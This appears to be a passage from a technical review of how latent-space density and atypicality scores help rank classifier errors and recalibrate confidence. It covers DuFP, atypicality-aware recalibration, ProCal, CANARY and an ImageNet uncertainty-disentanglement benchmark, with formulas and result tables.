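| Number of features | Fall in estimated density when r grows by 1% |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.02-fold |
| 64 | 1.9-fold |
| 512 | 163-fold |
| 768 | 2,080-fold |

With 512 features and two equally common classes, the formula gives the predicted class a posterior of 99.4% even when the image is only 1% farther from the rival class than from the predicted class. Such numbers are not believable as probabilities. Feature vectors often lie close to a surface with far fewer than d dimensions, in which case the formula exaggerates how fast the density falls.

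Ramalho and Miranda's distance statistics and Embedding Density avoid the exponent d by using the distances directly, and label agreement does not need the distances. Heng and Soh's neighbour score is log v − log u, where u is the distance to the k-th nearest correctly classified training image and v is the distance to the k-th nearest misclassified one. The density formula would multiply this difference by d and add a constant, which would not change the ranking.

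DuFP does compute the density, so it has to tame the numbers afterwards. It takes the logarithm of each score, which turns the exponent into a multiplier:

log ambiguity = d · log(r_ŷ / r_y*) + log(n_y* / n_ŷ)

where n is the number of training images in a class. It then rescales each logarithm so that the lowest value in the test batch becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Finally it combines them:

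combined score = (1 − λ) · ambiguity + λ · atypicality

with λ normally set to 0.2. Without the logarithms, one extreme image would ruin the rescaling. An image whose distance was 10% smaller than the largest in the batch would get an atypicality of practically zero with 512 features.

If all classes are the same size, d now cancels out, because the rescaling divides by a range that contains the same factor. If class sizes differ, d still matters, but it makes the size difference almost irrelevant. With 512 features, being ten times as common as the predicted class helps a rival class no more than being 0.5% closer would.

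The following example has three images, two equally common classes and λ = 0.2. The ambiguity and atypicality columns show the values after rescaling.

| Image | Distance to predicted class | Distance to rival | Ambiguity | Atypicality | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Near the boundary | 0.50 | 0.52 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.88 |
| Far from both classes | 1.00 | 1.20 | 0.86 | 1 | 0.89 |

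Ranking by ambiguity alone would put the boundary image first. Adding a little atypicality moves the remote image just ahead of it. But the remote image already had a high ambiguity score, because an image far from everything tends to be about equally far from every class. With the Gaussian curves, by contrast, the posterior became more certain further out. A high ambiguity score in DuFP therefore doesn't prove that two classes compete for the image.

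The rescaling also makes an image's score depend on the rest of the batch, so adding one very strange image can lower the atypicality of all the others. This does little harm when sorting a fixed batch, but it makes the combined score awkward to use with a permanent threshold for flagging images.

### The crescents and the six data sets

Li and colleagues plot the combined score on the "two moons" data set, two interlocking crescents on which each score alone has a blind spot. The combined score is low along the crescents and high both between and beyond them. They give no error rates for this example.

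The main experiment covered four image data sets, including ImageNet-100 (a 100-class subset of ImageNet), and two text data sets, AGNews (news stories) and DBPedia (encyclopaedia entries). Each data set had three versions. The clean version was the ordinary test set. The corrupted version had noise, blur, weather effects and digital faults in images, and typing and translation errors in text. In the adversarial version, half of the items came from the ordinary test set and half from standard attacks.

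Li and colleagues measured how early the errors appeared in the order with APFD, the average percentage of fault detection:

APFD = 1 − (average position of the errors) / N + 1/(2N)

where N is the number of images. A random order scores about 50%. A perfect order does not reach 100%, because the errors themselves take up the first positions: if half of the images are errors, the maximum is 75%. For a share p of errors, the measure relates to AUROC by

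APFD = 1 − p/2 − (1 − AUROC)(1 − p)

Each cell below gives DuFP's APFD, then the best APFD among four simple softmax scores, which include softmax confidence, softmax entropy and the margin between the top two probabilities.

| Data set (classifier) | Accuracy on clean data | Clean | Corrupted | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (ResNet-20) | 92.5% | 87.5 / 83.9 | 55.9 / 54.8 | 66.8 / 52.0 |
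| CIFAR-10 (ResNet-20) | 80.3% | 78.8 / 77.8 | 72.5 / 70.8 | 55.6 / 50.8 |
| SVHN (VGG-16) | 95.4% | 90.9 / 88.8 | 90.0 / 87.8 | 65.8 / 50.4 |
| ImageNet-100 (DeiT) | 88.8% | 87.4 / 87.0 | 86.6 / 86.3 | 85.1 / 84.5 |
| AGNews (BERT) | 93.5% | 86.3 / 85.1 | 74.8 / 73.2 | 76.5 / 75.8 |
| DBPedia (BERT) | 99.0% | 95.6 / 90.8 | 81.8 / 80.8 | 84.7 / 82.7 |

DuFP beat the simple scores in all 18 cases, but by widely varying amounts. Its largest gains were on adversarial clothes and house numbers, where the softmax scores were little better than a random order. Converted from APFD to AUROC, the results on clean CIFAR-10 were 0.86 for DuFP and 0.85 for softmax entropy. On clean ImageNet-100, the only set of full-size photographs, they were 0.921 for DuFP and 0.917 for the margin score. That is a small gain for the added time of a neighbour search. DuFP took almost five minutes on this set, including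 computing the training features, whereas the softmax scores took a few hundredths of a second.

The full comparison had 23 baselines, of which 22 could rank a whole batch. DuFP came first in 14 of the 18 cases and second in the other four. Its average rank was 1.2, and the next best was 5.8. A different method beat it each time:

| Case | Winner | Winner's APFD | DuFP's APFD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, corrupted | RTS | 58.9 | 55.9 |
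| CIFAR-10, adversarial | PRIMA | 56.4 | 55.6 |
| SVHN, adversarial | NAC | 69.4 | 65.8 |
| DBPedia, clean | DATIS | 95.7 | 95.6 |

None of these winners was consistently competitive with DuFP. NAC, for instance, which uses the number of neurons an image activates, scored only 31.9 on clean Fashion-MNIST, much worse than a random order. Several of the more elaborate baselines did not run on the transformer networks, so DuFP was compared with fewer methods on ImageNet-100 and the text sets.

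The baselines also included six versions of surprise adequacy, nearly all of which scored between 50 and 60. These scores provide little evidence about latent density as a warning sign, because Li and colleagues converted the surprise scores into a coverage measure instead of putting the most surprising images first. The coverage measure rewards a selection for spanning many levels of surprise, including low ones.

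### What each score contributes

Varying λ, the weight on atypicality, is a fairer test of density. DuFP ranks images by ambiguity alone at λ = 0 and by atypicality alone at λ = 1. As Li and colleagues increased λ across this range, APFD typically rose and then gradually fell, so a mixture worked better than either score alone. They conclude that ambiguity provides the main signal and that atypicality corrects some of its misses.

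Li and colleagues chose λ using a tenth of the training data, held out for this purpose. The usual value of 0.2 gives ambiguity four times the weight of atypicality. For ImageNet-100, the same procedure gave 0.01, so atypicality had almost no influence. They attribute this to the large number of features and the small number of images per class, which leave each class thinly spread in latent space. They recommend choosing a new λ for data sets like this one.

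The density estimator also mattered. They tried replacing nearest neighbours with a kernel density estimate, one Gaussian per class, a mixture of Gaussians, or a distribution designed for unit-length vectors, but nearest neighbours gave the highest APFD every time. Varying the number of neighbours thirtyfold changed the results by less than 2%.

In all these tests, a "bad" image is one that the classifier gets wrong. An ambiguous or badly blurred image therefore counts as good if the classifier's guess happens to match the recorded label. The weight of 0.2 is a good compromise for finding classifier errors, but a different weight might be better for finding poor photographs.

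### When most flagged images are good

How useful a flag based on any of these scores is depends on how common bad images are. Suppose 1% of 10,000 images are bad, and the flag marks 80% of the bad images and 5% of the good ones. A score with an AUROC of around 0.9 can achieve these rates.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad images | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Good images | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
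| Total | 575 | 9,425 | 10,000 |

Of the 575 flagged images, 80 (about 14%) are bad, so a person who checks them all will look at about six good images for every bad one. If 10% of all images were bad instead of 1%, 64% of the flagged images would be bad. With 1% bad images, lowering the false alarm rate from 5% to 1% would raise the share of flagged images that are bad from 14% to 45%.

The flag may still be good enough for filtering. Dropping all 575 flagged images removes less than 6% of the collection and reduces the share of bad images from 1% to 0.2%. The loss matters more if the good images among them are rare but valuable, such as an ultrasound scan of a patient with an implant.

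Embedding Density's results on ObjectNet show the same effect with real photographs. The AUROC was fairly high at 0.851, but the area under the precision-recall curve was only 0.0485. This area is roughly the share of flagged images that came from ObjectNet, averaged over all thresholds, so about 19 out of 20 flagged images were ordinary ImageNet photographs. Probably little more than 1% of the test images came from ObjectNet.

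The Mahalanobis distance had an area of 0.654 with ResNet-101, which makes it look more than ten times better. But Kazanskii and Kasianov's accuracy figures imply that at least 16% of the images in that test came from ObjectNet. The AUROCs, which do not depend on that share, were much closer, at 0.895 and 0.851.

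## Combining atypicality with classifier confidence

DuFP combines ambiguity and atypicality to decide which images a person should check first, but its score is not the probability that the classifier is right. Softmax confidence is supposed to be that probability. *Beyond Confidence* (Yuksekgonul, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found that softmax confidence is less trustworthy for atypical images and used latent density to correct it.

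### Calibration error

A classifier is well calibrated if it gets 70% of images right among those it classifies with 70% confidence, and likewise at every other level. To measure how far a classifier falls short of this, researchers sort its predictions into bins by confidence and average the gaps:

calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy in bin b − average confidence in bin b|, summed over the bins

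where n_b is the number of images in bin b and N the total.

Errors in opposite directions can cancel within a confidence bin. *Proximity-Informed Calibration for Deep Neural Networks* (Xiong, Deng and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two equally large groups of images, one from a sparse part of latent space and one from a dense part. The classifier gets 50% of the first group and 90% of the second right, but reports 70% confidence for every image. Its ordinary calibration error is zero, even though its confidence is off by 20 points in each group. Binning by density as well as confidence gives an error of 0.2. Xiong and colleagues prove that this measure, PIECE, is never smaller than the ordinary calibration error.

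### Input atypicality and class atypicality

Yuksekgonul and colleagues define the atypicality of an input x as

a(x) = −max log p(x | y), with the maximum taken over the classes y

An image is therefore atypical only if it is unusual for every class. DuFP instead uses the density of the predicted class, so a clear 4 that the classifier mistakes for a 9 can be atypical under DuFP but typical under this definition.

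To estimate a(x), they fit a Gaussian to each class's feature vectors, with one covariance matrix for all classes. This gives

a(x) = ½ · (smallest Mahalanobis distance to any class mean)² + constant

An image three units from its nearest class mean is 2.5 points more atypical than one that is two units away.

Class atypicality is −log p(y), where p(y) is the share of training images in the class. A class with 10% of the images scores 2.3, and one with 0.1% scores 6.9. Class atypicality is separate from the atypicality of the image itself, because an image can be a typical example of a rare class.

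### Four combinations

Atypicality is meant to show whether confidence is low because an image is unfamiliar or because it is ambiguous. The digits in the last column are illustrations.

| Atypicality | Confidence | Interpretation | A digit that would fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High | Reliable prediction | A neatly written 4 |
| Low | Low | Ambiguous image | A 4 whose top is half closed |
| High | High | Extrapolation, probably overconfident | A 7 in a rare script that the classifier calls a 1 |
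| High | Low | Untrustworthy prediction | A scribble |

Yuksekgonul and colleagues thus place ambiguous images among the typical ones. A density flag that treats low density as a sign of ambiguity would look for them in the wrong half of the table. (DDU also reads density and softmax output together, but it ignores the softmax output of unfamiliar images, whereas Yuksekgonul and colleagues correct it.)

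The definition of atypicality does not guarantee this placement, because an ambiguous image can also fall into a gap between classes. At the midpoint of the two bell curves, the highest class-conditional density is 88% of its peak value when m = 0.5 but only 14% when m = 2. The lower density would put the image in the bottom row with the scribbles.

### Accuracy at equal confidence

Yuksekgonul and colleagues grouped images by both confidence and atypicality, and found that within the same confidence range, accuracy fell and overconfidence grew as atypicality increased. This is more interesting than lower accuracy on atypical images overall, which would be unsurprising because those images are harder.

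The experiments covered balanced data sets (ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100) and imbalanced ones such as ImageNet-LT, a version of ImageNet in which some classes have many training images and others have few. On imbalanced data, class atypicality showed the same pattern, with less accurate and more overconfident predictions for rare classes.

Xiong and colleagues tested the claim independently in the same year, on 504 publicly available ImageNet classifiers. They measured density by the average distance to an image's ten nearest neighbours in the validation set, and compared the densest fifth of the images with the sparsest fifth. They drew 10,000 images from the dense group and paired them with sparse images of similar confidence, then did the same starting from the sparse group. If accuracy depended only on confidence, a classifier would be equally accurate on both matched groups. Accuracy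 differed significantly at the 5% level for over 80% of the classifiers, and for 72% after correction for multiple tests.

With 20,000 images on each side and an accuracy of around 80%, a difference of 0.8 percentage points is enough to be statistically significant, so a significant difference here may be small. The more accurate classifiers tended to show a larger difference, and among these, transformers were worse than convolutional networks.

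Overfitting is a likely explanation. Xiong and colleagues report that accuracy was 31.67 percentage points higher on training images than on validation images in sparse regions, but only 0.6 points higher in dense regions. A network can memorise an isolated training image and become confident about nearby images without learning anything that helps classify them.

### Why overconfidence grows away from the centre

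Yuksekgonul and colleagues also prove that overconfidence increases with atypicality in a simple model. There are two classes, the features are independent Gaussians, and the true probability of the positive class follows a logistic curve:

p(+ | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β·x))

The true curve is logistic, and the learner fits a logistic model, estimating the coefficients β by maximum likelihood. The number of features is a fixed fraction of the number of training examples, and the true coefficients are small. Atypicality in this model is distance from the centre of the data. If we divide the inputs into equal-sized groups by atypicality, the learner is overconfident on average, and its overconfidence increases with each group further from the centre.

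This happens because the learner fits some of the noise in the labels, which makes the estimated coefficients too large. The table shows the effect at four distances along the direction of β if they were 25% too large.

| True score β·x | True probability | Estimated probability | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.550 | 0.562 | 0.012 |
| 0.5 | 0.622 | 0.651 | 0.029 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.777 | 0.046 |
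| 4 | 0.982 | 0.993 | 0.011 |

Near the centre, the score is almost zero, so stretching it makes little difference. The same percentage error matters more further out. Very far out, both probabilities approach one and the gap between them closes again. The theorem therefore needs small coefficients, which keep nearly all the data in the range where the gap is still growing.

The theorem is weaker than the experimental finding. In its proof, overconfidence depends on confidence alone, so two points with equal confidence would get the same correction whatever their distance from the centre. Atypical points are more overconfident because they tend to have more extreme scores. The evidence that atypicality matters at equal confidence comes only from experiments.

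### Atypicality-aware recalibration

Temperature scaling, the standard fix for overconfidence, divides all class scores by one number T, chosen on labelled images held back from training. A T above 1 makes every prediction less confident without changing the order of the classes, so accuracy stays the same. However, a single T that is right on average will be too high for typical images and too low for atypical ones. Xiong and colleagues found that temperature scaling hardly reduced the accuracy difference between their matched groups.

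Atypicality-aware recalibration (AAR) lets the correction vary with the image:

log p_new(y | x) = φ(a) · log p(y | x) + s_y + constant

φ(a) = c₀ + c₁a + c₂a²

It works as follows:

1. Fit the Gaussians to the training images.
2. Compute the atypicality a of each image in a held-out calibration set.
3. Choose c₀, c₁, c₂ and one offset s_y per class so that the new probabilities fit the calibration labels as well as possible, measured by cross-entropy.
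4. For a new image, compute a, apply the formula and rescale the probabilities to add up to one.

For ImageNet this means choosing 1,003 numbers, and the classifier itself needs no retraining.

Suppose a classifier gives 90% to a common disease and 10% to a rare one. If the scan is typical and φ is 1, the probabilities are unchanged. If the scan is atypical and φ is 0.5, the odds fall from 9:1 to 3:1 and the confidence to 75%. With an offset of 1.5 for the rare disease, the common disease is still the prediction for the typical scan, at 67%, but the rare one becomes the prediction for the atypical scan, at 60%. The offsets allow AAR to change the predicted class, and φ makes a change more likely for atypical images.

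AAR reduced calibration error on both balanced and imbalanced data sets, and it also raised accuracy on the imbalanced ones. Without the offsets, a positive φ cannot change which class ranks first. An accuracy gain over temperature scaling therefore doesn't prove that latent density was useful, since offsets alone can correct a classifier that underpredicts rare classes.

The gain in calibration depends heavily on the density estimator. For a ResNet-50, Yuksekgonul and colleagues report these calibration errors in the most atypical fifth of the images:

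| Estimator of atypicality | Temperature scaling | AAR |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussians with shared covariance | 0.049 | 0.031 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.039 | 0.038 |

Temperature scaling does not use atypicality, so its two figures differ only because the estimators rank different images as the most atypical. The group selected with the Gaussians had a larger error, and AAR removed over a third of that error. The group selected with nearest neighbours left almost no room for improvement. The test also favours AAR somewhat, because it groups the images by the same score that AAR uses to correct their confidence.

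However, Xiong and colleagues' own method, ProCal, successfully uses nearest neighbours for recalibration. One version estimates how often each pair of confidence and density values occurs among correct and incorrect predictions, then applies Bayes' rule to get the probability that a prediction is correct. Another sorts predictions into bins by confidence and density and moves the confidence in each bin halfway towards the bin's accuracy. The table shows calibration errors in percentage points for a ResNet-50 on iNaturalist 2021, an imbalanced collection of wildlife photographs, including PIECE, which bins predictions by density as well as confidence.

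| Recalibration method | Error without density | Error with ProCal | PIECE without density | PIECE with ProCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.85 | 0.78 | 4.91 | 1.51 |
| Temperature scaling | 2.03 | 0.70 | 2.34 | 1.43 |
| Ensemble temperature scaling | 1.12 | 0.66 | 1.79 | 1.38 |
| Multi-isotonic regression | 1.05 | 0.98 | 1.63 | 1.64 |

A more flexible recalibration method achieves most of the drop from 4.85 without any density estimate. Compared with the best such method, using density lowers the ordinary error from 1.05 to 0.66 and PIECE from 1.63 to 1.38.

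### Prediction sets

A classifier can also return a set of classes instead of one. Conformal prediction uses calibration data to make these sets large enough that a chosen share of them, such as 90%, contain the correct class. The guarantee holds on average over all images, so a method could reach 90% even if the sets contained the correct class for 98% of the typical half and 82% of the atypical half.

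Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that standard prediction sets include the correct label too rarely for atypical images. They grouped the calibration images by confidence and atypicality and chose a separate threshold for each group, which brought the groups' coverage closer to the target. However, each threshold is then based on fewer calibration images.

*Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores* (2025) addresses the same problem but pairs confidence with a trust score instead of atypicality. A trust score compares an image's distance to the predicted class with its distance to the nearest other class. The trust score resembles DuFP's ambiguity more than DuFP's atypicality.

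### Skin lesions across skin tones

Xiong and colleagues illustrate the danger with a hypothetical dark-skinned patient who has a 40% risk of skin cancer. The classifier's training data contain few images of dark skin, and it is 98% confident that the patient has no cancer. One remedy is to recalibrate separately for each skin tone, but hospitals may not record it or may not want a system that depends on it.

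Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested whether atypicality could take its place. They used Fitzpatrick17k, a set of 16,577 clinical photographs of skin conditions, with labels for skin tone on the six-step Fitzpatrick scale. They trained classifiers to recognise the type of condition and compared three ways to recalibrate them:

- temperature scaling with one temperature for everybody
- temperature scaling with a separate temperature for each skin tone
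- AAR, which never saw the skin tone labels

The first two gave almost the same results, so knowing the skin tone helped very little when only the temperature could change. AAR improved both calibration and accuracy across the skin tone groups, including the group with the worst results. For AAR, the researchers used the skin tone labels only to score the results.

It is less certain that atypicality produced the improvement. Of the 16,577 photographs, 10,886 show inflammatory conditions, so a system that always answered "inflammatory" would be right 66% of the time. With classes this unequal, the offsets could raise accuracy a lot, and they are the same for all skin tones. Neither version of temperature scaling has offsets. Running AAR with the offsets but a constant φ would show how much the density estimate contributes. Overall accuracy is also a crude measure here, because it counts a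 missed melanoma the same as a mislabeled harmless rash.

### How much atypicality adds to a ranking

Better probabilities do not necessarily help in choosing which images to reject. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and fitted a logistic regression to predict its errors from softmax confidence, softmax entropy and the distance to the centre of the predicted class.

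| Score | AUROC for finding errors | Errors among the 5,000 most trusted images |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.923 | 8 |
| Softmax entropy | 0.923 | 8 |
| Distance | 0.822 | 48 |
| Confidence and entropy | 0.924 | 8 |
| All three | 0.881 | 34 |

Adding distance made the ranking clearly worse. The regression could have given distance no weight, so the loss comes from the weight it learned from only 76 errors. Gogulapati suggests that the regression is fitted to give good probabilities rather than a good ranking, and that noise in the distance reshuffles the many images with confidence close to 1. The regression's probabilities were slightly better calibrated with distance (calibration error 0.019) than without it (0.026), though with so few errors the difference means little.

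The worse ranking reduces the share of images that can be accepted under a guaranteed error rate. Gogulapati looked for rejection rules that would guarantee, with 95% certainty, an error rate of at most 5% among the accepted images. With 1,000 labelled calibration images, the rule based on entropy accepted 84.8% of the test images and the rule based on the three-way combination accepted 80.6%. With 250 calibration images, the entropy rule still accepted 70.8%, but no rule that used distance met the guarantee.

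The experiment used one network, one training run and a distance that ignores correlations between features. The network also tended to assign lower confidence to distant images, the reverse of the situation in the theorem, so confidence already contained part of the information in the distance.

Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, examined this overlap on ImageNet. They varied how a density score is built and measured its AUROC for finding errors, both alone and combined with softmax confidence. Comparing an image with its predicted class instead of the whole training set raised AUROC by 5.6 percentage points when the score was used alone, but by only about 0.2 in combination. Their explanation is that distances in latent space mostly reflect how well the classes are separated, which the softmax layer already captures.

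Their own detector, CANARY, is designed to keep only the part of the atypicality signal that confidence misses. It removes the 512 directions in which the training features vary most, then measures the distance to the 100th nearest training image of the predicted class in the remaining directions. The final score combines this distance with confidence, which gets between 70% and 95% of the weight. The table gives the average AUROC for finding errors over 77 sets of shifted images, 75 of which contain artificial damage.

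| Score | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.854 | 0.853 | 0.832 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.423 | 0.807 | 0.776 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.494 | 0.525 | 0.684 |
| CANARY | 0.855 | 0.858 | 0.841 |

CANARY rarely did worse than confidence, but it added at most 0.009. It helped most where confidence was unreliable. Shin and Kim checked this with two versions of the same ViT-B/16 network that differed only in their final training. The version with less reliable confidence gained 0.42 percentage points, and the other gained 0.08.

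The Mahalanobis distance in the table comes from Gaussians with a shared covariance matrix, like the input atypicality of Yuksekgonul and colleagues. It detected errors fairly well on ConvNeXt-B but did worse than guessing on ViT-B/16, where misclassified images tended to look more typical than correctly classified ones. Shin and Kim found that the leftover features are nearly Gaussian in some networks and heavy-tailed in others, and that no single parametric model suited them all. Using nearest neighbours within the predicted class worked almost as well as the best estimator everywhere. No atypicality score can catch an image that looks thoroughly typical of the wrong class.

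### Recalibration on real shifts

AAR is one of several methods that adjust confidence by density. Another, density-aware calibration (DAC), sets a temperature for each image from its nearest-neighbour distances at several layers of the network. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, tested DAC on realistic changes such as new hospital scanners, different staining of tissue samples and photographs from other regions. DAC substantially lowered calibration error on mammograms, but on tissue samples it raised the error for some recalibration methods. It had very little effect on chest X-rays and two sets of everyday photographs.

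For single networks, it was simpler and more effective to add unrelated pictures of textures to the calibration set, about one for every ten ordinary images. Ordinary temperature scaling with these extra pictures was the most consistent method across the eight tasks, though it sometimes made calibration worse on images without a shift. Roschewitz and colleagues did not test AAR, so its performance on such shifts is still unknown.

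Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Typicalness-Aware Learning for Failure Detection*, account for typicality during training to keep the network from becoming overconfident when it fits atypical images. On CIFAR-100, they report an improvement of more than 5% in the area under the risk–coverage curve, which averages the error rate among accepted images over all rejection thresholds. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) applies a density-dependent temperature to 3D object detectors.

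*Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (2026) uses an example's location in a learned representation instead of its density. It averages the gap between confidence and outcome over nearby examples, which reveals where a classifier is overconfident and where it is underconfident. AAR, by contrast, gives two images with the same class probabilities and density the same correction, even if they lie in different sparse regions and the classifier is overconfident in one and underconfident in the other.

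## Human disagreement and corrupted photographs on ImageNet

*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) uses the votes of several annotators to test whether low density marks the ImageNet photographs that people find ambiguous. Most tests of error detection and calibration can't show this because they compare a classifier with only one recorded label per image. The paper also measures how well density scores detect corrupted photographs and classification errors.

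### Many methods, one network

Mucsányi and colleagues reimplemented 19 methods of measuring uncertainty, including deep ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout, DDU and a version of the Mahalanobis distance. On ImageNet, they built each method on the same pretrained ResNet-50 and trained it for another 50 passes through the training set. They ran each method with five random seeds. The baseline, a plain classifier with no added uncertainty method, reached 78.5% accuracy. Only 18 methods have ImageNet results because DUQ had memory and stability problems on that dataset.

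Their Mahalanobis method is more elaborate than the distance in the last latent space. It measures the distance D to the nearest class mean at several layers of the network and combines the results:

score = Σ w_ℓ · D_ℓ², summed over the layers ℓ

Before measuring an image, the method alters its pixels slightly to bring it closer to the nearest class, which should widen the gap between familiar and unfamiliar images. A logistic regression then learns the weights w_ℓ from a mixture of clean and corrupted photographs. No other method in the benchmark needed examples of corrupted images.

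DDU measures ambiguity with softmax entropy, so Mucsányi and colleagues used its density only in the corruption test. The Mahalanobis method is therefore the only pure density score they compared with human judgement on ImageNet.

### Agreement with annotators

Mucsányi and colleagues measured ambiguity using ImageNet-ReaL, a set of new labels for ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs. They calculated the entropy of the annotators' votes for each image, then the rank correlation between these entropies and each uncertainty score. A correlation of 0 means no consistent relationship. Even a perfect uncertainty score would fall short of 1, because many images tie at zero entropy.

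Almost all methods had a correlation between 0.37 and 0.46 with human disagreement. The Mahalanobis score was uncorrelated, so flagging the photographs it ranks as least typical would find ambiguous ones about as often as picking at random. On generated digits, by contrast, Mahalanobis distance had ranked ambiguous images as more typical than clear ones.

Mucsányi and colleagues count the Mahalanobis score's lack of correlation with human disagreement as a strength. A detector of unfamiliar images should not flag a familiar kind of photograph just because people disagree about its label. A second score can flag ambiguous images. The baseline classifier's uncertainty score would be a simple choice, and its correlation with the Mahalanobis score was only 0.15.

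The usual way to get two scores is to split the uncertainty of a single method, as in the ensemble equation that Mukhoti and colleagues used to filter their generated digits. Mucsányi and colleagues tried this with 12 methods, and the resulting aleatoric and epistemic scores were so strongly correlated (0.78 to 0.99) that the two together provide little more information than one.

Mucsányi and colleagues call two scores disentangled only if each tracks its own kind of uncertainty and is largely unaffected by the other kind. A low correlation with human disagreement is therefore not enough, since a random number would have one too. The Mahalanobis score is unaffected by ambiguity, but the corruption test raises doubts about how well it detects unfamiliar images in general. The baseline's score also changes with corruption. The pair is therefore a starting point, as Mucsányi and colleagues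 describe it.

### Detecting corrupted photographs

The corruption test mixed equal numbers of ordinary photographs and damaged photographs from ImageNet-C. The damaged ones covered every kind of corruption in the dataset at severity two out of five, which lowers classification accuracy by 27%. With a good score, the damaged photographs should rank as more uncertain than the ordinary ones.

| Severity | Result |
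|---|---|
| 2 | Mahalanobis came first and DDU last, with an AUROC of 0.675 |
| 3 | Deep and shallow ensembles overtook Mahalanobis |
| 4 and 5 | Mahalanobis did worse than the baseline classifier |

(A shallow ensemble is a cheaper version of a deep one, with several output layers on a shared network.)

The Mahalanobis method learned its weights from corruptions of severity two, the same kind it then had to detect. All methods improved with heavier damage, but Mahalanobis improved least. Mucsányi and colleagues suggest that it had specialised in the severity it was trained on. Its first-place result is therefore weak evidence that latent density is good at detecting damage.

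DDU had no such training, so its last place is a fairer result for plain latent density. However, the number of features may have hurt its ranking. DDU estimates a separate covariance matrix for each class, and ImageNet has only about 1,300 training images per class, fewer than a ResNet-50's 2,048 features, so each matrix has directions with no measured spread. The Mahalanobis method avoids this by estimating one matrix from all 1.28 million images. Mucsányi and colleagues did not test whether this problem explains DDU's result.

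They also chose each method's training settings by how well it predicted errors, so nobody had tuned DDU for detecting corruption.

### Predicting errors

Most methods had AUROCs within 0.014 of the baseline's for predicting whether a classification was correct, but the Mahalanobis score could hardly distinguish correct from incorrect predictions on ordinary photographs. It did better on a mixture of clean and corrupted photographs, because the classifier makes more mistakes on the corrupted ones.

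Ramalho and Miranda found that Mahalanobis distance can predict errors on ImageNet much better than this, using a different network and no training on corruptions. The version in the benchmark may have lost this ability by learning to detect blur and noise. If so, the same training could partly explain the missing correlation with human disagreement, and a simpler density score might behave differently.

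PostNet, another method in the benchmark, estimates a latent density for each class and turns it into evidence for that class. It was among the best at predicting errors, but so was Evidential Deep Learning (EDL), a related method that doesn't estimate density. Density may therefore not explain PostNet's success. Both methods also classified less accurately than the others, and they lost their advantage when Mucsányi and colleagues compared methods at similar accuracy.

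Some of the answers that these tests count as errors are acceptable. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) introduced the ReaL labels, which raised the measured accuracy of a ResNet-50 from 76.1% to 82.9%. When a test counts an acceptable answer as an error, it wrongly penalizes a score that gives the image low uncertainty.

### CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10H

Mucsányi and colleagues repeated the experiments on CIFAR-10 with a Wide-ResNet-28-10. They measured ambiguity with CIFAR-10H, which has a full distribution of human labels for each of the 10,000 test images. *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (Peterson, Battleday and colleagues, 2019) introduced this dataset. About 50 people labelled each image, compared with five for ImageNet-ReaL.

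The Mahalanobis method was again the best at detecting corruptions of severity two, by a wide margin. The gap was smaller for more severe corruptions, though perhaps only because Mahalanobis was already close to the maximum. The best methods predicted errors with an AUROC of around 0.95.

On CIFAR-10, the method that best matched human disagreement was a network with an extra output trained to predict whether its classification is correct. Two methods that matched human disagreement worse than the baseline on ImageNet were among the best on CIFAR-10. The correlation between the rankings of methods on the two data sets was only 0.084 for matching human disagreement and 0.368 for detecting corruption. Density results on small pictures are therefore a poor guide to results on full-size photographs, although part of the difference comes from how the two sets of human labels were made.

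### Are ambiguous photographs in sparse regions?

ImageNet has fewer ambiguous photographs than clear ones. Mucsányi and colleagues argue that classifiers therefore learn less about the ambiguous ones, so the data itself creates some link between ambiguity and epistemic uncertainty. To estimate the strength of this link, they correlated annotator disagreement with how much each method's predictions varied for the same image. The correlation was at most 0.45 on ImageNet and 0.39 on CIFAR-10, too low to explain the correlations of 0.78 and above between the paired scores.

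If ambiguous photographs lie in sparse regions of latent space because ImageNet contains few of them, a density flag could find some of them on ImageNet but fail on a collection that contains many. On Dirty-MNIST, where half the training images were generated to be ambiguous, the densities of clear and ambiguous digits overlapped.

However, variation between predictions is not latent density, and the Mahalanobis score showed no such link. A minority of images can also form a dense cluster. For example, few ImageNet photographs show a desktop computer, but a typical one has several correct labels. Beyer and colleagues found that 87% of the images in the "desktop computer" class also contain a monitor and 78% a keyboard, which are both ImageNet classes.

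### What the votes measure

Beyer and colleagues had people label only 24,889 of the 50,000 photographs. They first collected suggested labels from a group of image classifiers. If these all agreed with the original label, the photograph kept it without human review. An unrated photograph has only its original label, so its entropy in the benchmark is presumably zero.

If so, about half of the photographs count as unambiguous because classifiers, not people, agreed on them. This favours density scores less than scores based on class probabilities, which tend to be high for images that other classifiers also find difficult. Suppose half of the images are unrated and every rated image has a different level of disagreement. A score that puts all rated images above all unrated ones, but orders the rated ones at random, would have a correlation of 0.80 with human disagreement. The best possible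 value would be 0.94. Real scores separate the two groups much less well, but part of their correlation of 0.37 to 0.46 could come from this selection by classifiers.

The raters saw up to eight suggested labels at a time and answered "yes", "no" or "maybe" for each. If all five say yes to both "hammer" and "screwdriver", the votes split evenly between two classes and the entropy is 0.69, even though nobody is in doubt about the picture. The entropy is also 0.69 if the raters cannot tell whether an animal is a wolf or a husky and split evenly between the two. About 29% of the photographs that Beyer and colleagues relabelled contain several objects or belong to classes with near-identical meanings, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses". There is no obvious reason for latent density to be low for any of these photographs.

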